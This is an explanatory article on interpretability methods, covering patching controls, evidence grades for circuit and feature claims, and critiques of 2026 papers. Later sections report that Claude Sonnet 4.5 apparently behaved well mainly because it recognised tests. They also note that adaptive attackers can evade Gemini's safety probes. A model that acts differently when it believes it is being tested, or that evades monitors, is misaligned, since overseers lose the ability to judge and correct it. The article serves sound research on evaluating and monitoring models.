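- **Random units of equal size.** Match the mix of heads and MLP blocks as well as the number. If too few units of one type remain outside the circuit, test a smaller circuit.
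- **Other tasks' circuits.** Include at least one unrelated task, and find all the circuits with the same method and settings.
- **Held-out prompts.** Use new templates as well as new names, and report the spread of scores along with the average.
- **A second search method.** Compare the overlap between methods with the overlap between tasks, and patch the units on which the methods disagree.
- **Both patching directions.** Corrupt everything outside the circuit in the clean run, then restore only the circuit in the corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that the second test lets clean information leave the circuit through other connections, so success there doesn't show that the circuit can do the task alone.

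## How strong a claim each result supports

Controls like these show how well a result holds up, and the wording of a claim should reflect that. Validation, meaning how many ways of being wrong the researcher has ruled out, is separate from granularity, which is the size of the unit. A finding about a layer shouldn't be worded as preliminary, or one about a feature as an explanation, just because of the unit's size.

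Suppose one researcher patches the residual stream at the last token after layer 15, in both directions, on 300 prompts with new wording, and gets a large effect every time. Another finds an SAE feature and labels it "money" because the ten texts that activate it most all mention money. The claim about the layer is stronger, even though the unit is a vector with thousands of coordinates, because the label is still an untested hypothesis.

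*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for claims about SAE features, so the strength of the evidence varies while the size of the unit stays the same. A feature's label has weak support if it rests on a few selected texts, moderate support if it predicts when the feature will activate on unseen texts, and stronger support if it also survives near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. For a claim about what the feature does in the model, activation at the right time is weak evidence, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. The evidence is stronger if the study also controls for reconstruction error and tests alternative pathways.

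### Five claims and the evidence for each

The table below arranges advice from Heimersheim and Nanda, Lamsiyah and colleagues, and the validation studies described earlier. It is not a published standard.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording that would overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The difference between the prompts passes through this layer and position | Patching the stream vector there changes the answer, including on held-out prompts, and patching other positions at that depth does much less | "The model works out the answer at layer 15" |
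| 2. This component contributes to the effect | Patching it alone changes the answer more than patching similar components, with results for both directions and a check for backups | "This head retrieves the answer" |
| 3. A acts on C through B | Patching only what A passes to B reproduces most of A's effect on C, and patching A's direct path to C does little | "A controls C" |
| 4. This neuron or feature carries this variable | The label survives near misses, and copying in the unit's value changes the answer only when the variable differs between the prompts | "This is the model's concept of X" |
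| 5. This circuit is the mechanism of the behaviour | Tests of its parts and paths, faithfulness and completeness on new prompts, and results that rule out rival circuits | "The model always does the task this way" |

The first claim includes the phrase "the difference between the prompts" because patching can't detect anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the Colosseum and the Louvre are both landmarks.

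*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) separates claims that a component, path or circuit supports a behaviour from claims that a high-level model describes the network. The first three rows contain claims of the first kind. The last two add an interpretation in human terms, so repeating the same patching experiment on more prompts won't establish them. The paper also treats a patching score as an average over a chosen set of interventions, so researchers have good reason to report how they chose those interventions.

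### One project from a layer to a circuit

An invented project shows how the wording of a claim can change as the work proceeds. The model has 24 layers with eight heads each. The clean prompt is "Ana lives in Spain. She pays in" (euros), and the corrupted prompt replaces Spain with Japan (yen). The dataset has 200 such pairs, each with one country that uses the euro and one outside Europe. The logit difference between the two currencies averages 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, so there are 8 points to restore.

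Restoring the stream vector at the last token after layer 11 raises the logit difference only to −3.6, which closes 5 per cent of the gap. Restoring it after layer 15 raises the difference to 3.2, which closes 90 per cent, or 88 per cent on 100 pairs with different wording. These results support the claim that most of the information distinguishing the two countries reaches the last token between layers 11 and 15.

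Of the 32 heads in layers 12 to 15, head 14.3 has the largest effect. Restoring it raises the logit difference from −4 to 0, half of the gap. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2.4, a fifth of the gap. For a typical head in these layers, both effects are about 1 per cent of the gap. Other heads may partly compensate when 14.3 is corrupted, so the author writes that it "contributes" rather than that it "is responsible for" the behaviour.

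Path patching then shows where the head's output goes. Corrupting the head's whole output lowers the logit difference by 1.6 points. Corrupting only what it passes to MLP block 17 lowers the difference by 1.2 points, and corrupting only its direct contribution to the logits lowers it by 0.2 points. So on these prompts, most of the head's effect goes through block 17.

A sparse autoencoder for that block's output has a feature that is active on Spain, France and Italy but not on Japan, India or Mexico, and it promotes the token "euros". The author labels it "uses the euro" and tests the label by adding European countries with their own currencies, such as Sweden and Denmark. The last column below shows the effect of copying the feature's strength from each group into the Japan prompts.

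| Countries | Prompts where the feature is active | Gain for "euros" over "yen" |
|---|---|---|
| New euro countries | 47 of 50 | 1.0 |
| European countries with their own currencies | 44 of 50 | 0.9 |
| Other countries outside Europe | 2 of 50 | 0.0 |

If the feature represented "uses the euro", copying its strength from a Sweden prompt should have no effect. It has nearly as much effect as copying it from a Spain prompt, so the author has to withdraw the label. "European country" fits better but needs testing on new prompts. The original pairs could not distinguish the two labels, because they contrasted euro countries in Europe only with countries outside Europe.

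The three earlier claims are still supported, because none of them was about currency. A claim that head 14.3 "detects countries that use the euro" would have lost its support too.

The author also has a circuit of 15 components, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the original pairs and a completeness score of 0.45, where a perfect circuit scores 0. On new pairs that contrast Spain with Sweden, faithfulness falls to 0.30. The author should stop here and report that 15 components reproduce most of the preference for "euros" over a currency from outside Europe. The circuit doesn't explain how the model links a country to its currency. Finding that out would require returning to residual-stream patching with the Spain–Sweden pairs.

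In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), ablating five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 on clock-time sums and by at most 0.486 on any other task. Probes could read information about the task from the heads' outputs, and restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the ablation damage. These results alone do not establish that this head determines whether the model adds or subtracts.

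Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. The rise was larger, 1.338, in a control where both prompts used the same operation, so the head was carrying something broader about the prompt than the operation. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. The test detected some transferable signals that were planted or already known, but Quirke acknowledges that this doesn't prove it would detect one in these heads.

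### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Two position papers from 2026 propose general rules for matching claims to evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference. The ladder has three rungs, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

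- **Association.** Activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about influence under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new ways of getting round refusals.
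- **Counterfactual.** The model complied with one particular harmful request, and the researcher asks whether a specific change would have made it refuse that time. The answer applies to that one run.

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Most patching results are average effects over a set of prompts, so they belong on the second rung.

The third rung is easier to reach for neural networks than in medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a patch and check directly what one named change would have done. It's much harder to show that no other circuit could explain the behaviour, or that a feature's label is correct. Joshi and colleagues put these harder claims on the third rung too, so that rung covers some quite different problems.

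A paper that calls its method counterfactual is not necessarily claiming third-rung evidence, because usage of the term varies. The survey by Aaron Mueller and colleagues uses "counterfactual interventions" for the whole family of methods that includes patching, while Joshi and colleagues, Mueller among them, put patching on the rung below counterfactuals.

### How often the wording goes further than the method

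Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. For example, they put "mediates" on the interventional rung and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the highest rung. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap. The gap was one rung in 76 of these, typically because a paper used patching and then described what a component "encodes" or "performs". It was two rungs in the other 23, as when a paper used a probing result to claim that the model encodes something. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent), so a shortage of space doesn't explain the gaps. The average rate was 64 per cent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent for applied work.

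The precise figure deserves little weight, because language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of scores with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then scored the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their rates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, and Opus's rate fell to 42 per cent. Joshi and colleagues had set in advance a minimum agreement of 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models' agreement was 0.66 on the rung of the method but only 0.56 on the rung of the wording. Humans checked 43 claims from 12 papers and a calibration set of about 25 claims.

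The scoring rules were also strict. A hedged phrase such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even if it just meant the circuit found in that paper. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gaps depended only on rules like these lowered the overall rate to 47 per cent.

The appendix isn't consistent about these words either. The annotators' codebook puts "encodes" on the highest rung, but a checklist for authors at the end of the appendix puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. An author who followed the checklist could describe a probing result that way and end up with a two-rung gap. The study is decent evidence that strong wording is common and that readers disagree about what it implies. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the gap rate as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy.

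### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu are less concerned with individual words. They want authors to state what has to be true for their evidence to single out one mechanism, and they propose five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each one.
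4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if a key assumption turned out to be false.

In the currency project, one assumption would have been that the two groups of countries differ in no relevant way except their currencies. Writing that down would probably have exposed the problem before the author labelled any features. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections may become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and ways to falsify them.

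Lin and Liu's evidence that authors don't already do this is weaker than their proposal. None of their ten hand-picked papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but six discussed some. Only one person coded those papers. They found no such section in the larger set of 30 either, but the two people who coded that set never saw the main texts. Those coders also agreed only modestly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance). Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a validation score as if it identified the cause, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

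Some of Lin and Liu's summaries of other papers are wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads in the indirect-object study, but the published circuit has 26. They list no falsification test for that paper, although Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and wrote that it "fails to pass the most challenging tests". They also criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

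Lin and Liu also misdescribe that later paper. Its example is a single misleading direction that works through a dormant pathway, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe it, but Lin and Liu report that patching an orthogonal direction produced the same change as patching the apparently correct one. These mistakes are a reason to distrust the coding of individual papers, but they don't undermine the five requirements, which would be worth following even if half the field already did so.

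### When a coarse result is enough

Some researchers think a finding can be valuable without identifying a mechanism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it has largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It now judges research by its results on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal with future ones. The team recommends trying simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering first, and using complicated methods only if those fail.

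Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The team concluded that "partial understanding sufficed".

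That is a fair description if the aim was to show that the original score of zero was unreliable. Treating 8 per cent as the model's real rate also assumes that the subtraction removed the model's awareness of the test without causing the misbehaviour in some other way. Even a practical use of a direction can therefore depend on what it represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that steering is evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, an explanation, because it can affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways. The DeepMind team also describes ruling out side effects as a core difficulty in this kind of work.

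Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that will still hold outside that task. They cite SAE probes that fail when the type of input changes, and argue that a theory of identifiability would make such failures predictable. The DeepMind team already warns about this problem, using the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends testing on different distributions and actively looking for ways the proxy could mislead. It also accepts testable predictions about a mechanism as proxy tasks, so the two sides agree more than the word "pragmatic" suggests.

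One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post raises a different objection, arguing that asking for a clear route to impact within about ten years steers researchers away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The team concedes that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks the average researcher already leans too far that way.

### Both positions on one case

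In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the residual stream at one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes rely only on an association between the activations and these requests. The team didn't look for the responsible heads or neurons, and they made no claim about how the model represents malicious intent.

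That was enough to make the probes useful. The best ones performed about as well as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the roughly 8 per cent of cases where the probe was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the error rate further, though the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Producing a circuit diagram would have taken more work and might not have helped.

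But the probes also failed as Joshi and colleagues would expect. Probes trained on short prompts didn't generalise well to long ones. Averaging a score over every token can cause this, because a longer prompt dilutes the high scores. For example, if 50 tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a 100-token prompt but only 0.005 in a 10,000-token prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues introduced a probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead, which would score 1 in both cases. They found that good results across different kinds of input required both a suitable design and varied training data.

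The pragmatic approach worked here because the team found the failure by testing on long prompts and fixed it without identifying any mechanism. Joshi and colleagues' framework explains why high accuracy on short prompts wasn't evidence about long ones, but it didn't provide the fix. Its main practical use would have been to improve the paper's wording, which was already good. Joshi and colleagues use the paper in their pilot study as an example of careful language because it reports that probes "fail to generalise" and makes no claim about what the model "encodes".

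The pragmatic case is weaker against attackers who adapt to the probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of such attacks. A developer can test long prompts or multi-turn conversations in advance, but an adaptive attacker keeps looking for inputs that nobody has tested. Knowing what the probe responds to, and whether an attacker could change that without changing the request, might help to predict some of those failures. Learning this would require evidence closer to that for claim 4, and the Gemini study didn't test whether such evidence would make the probes harder to fool.
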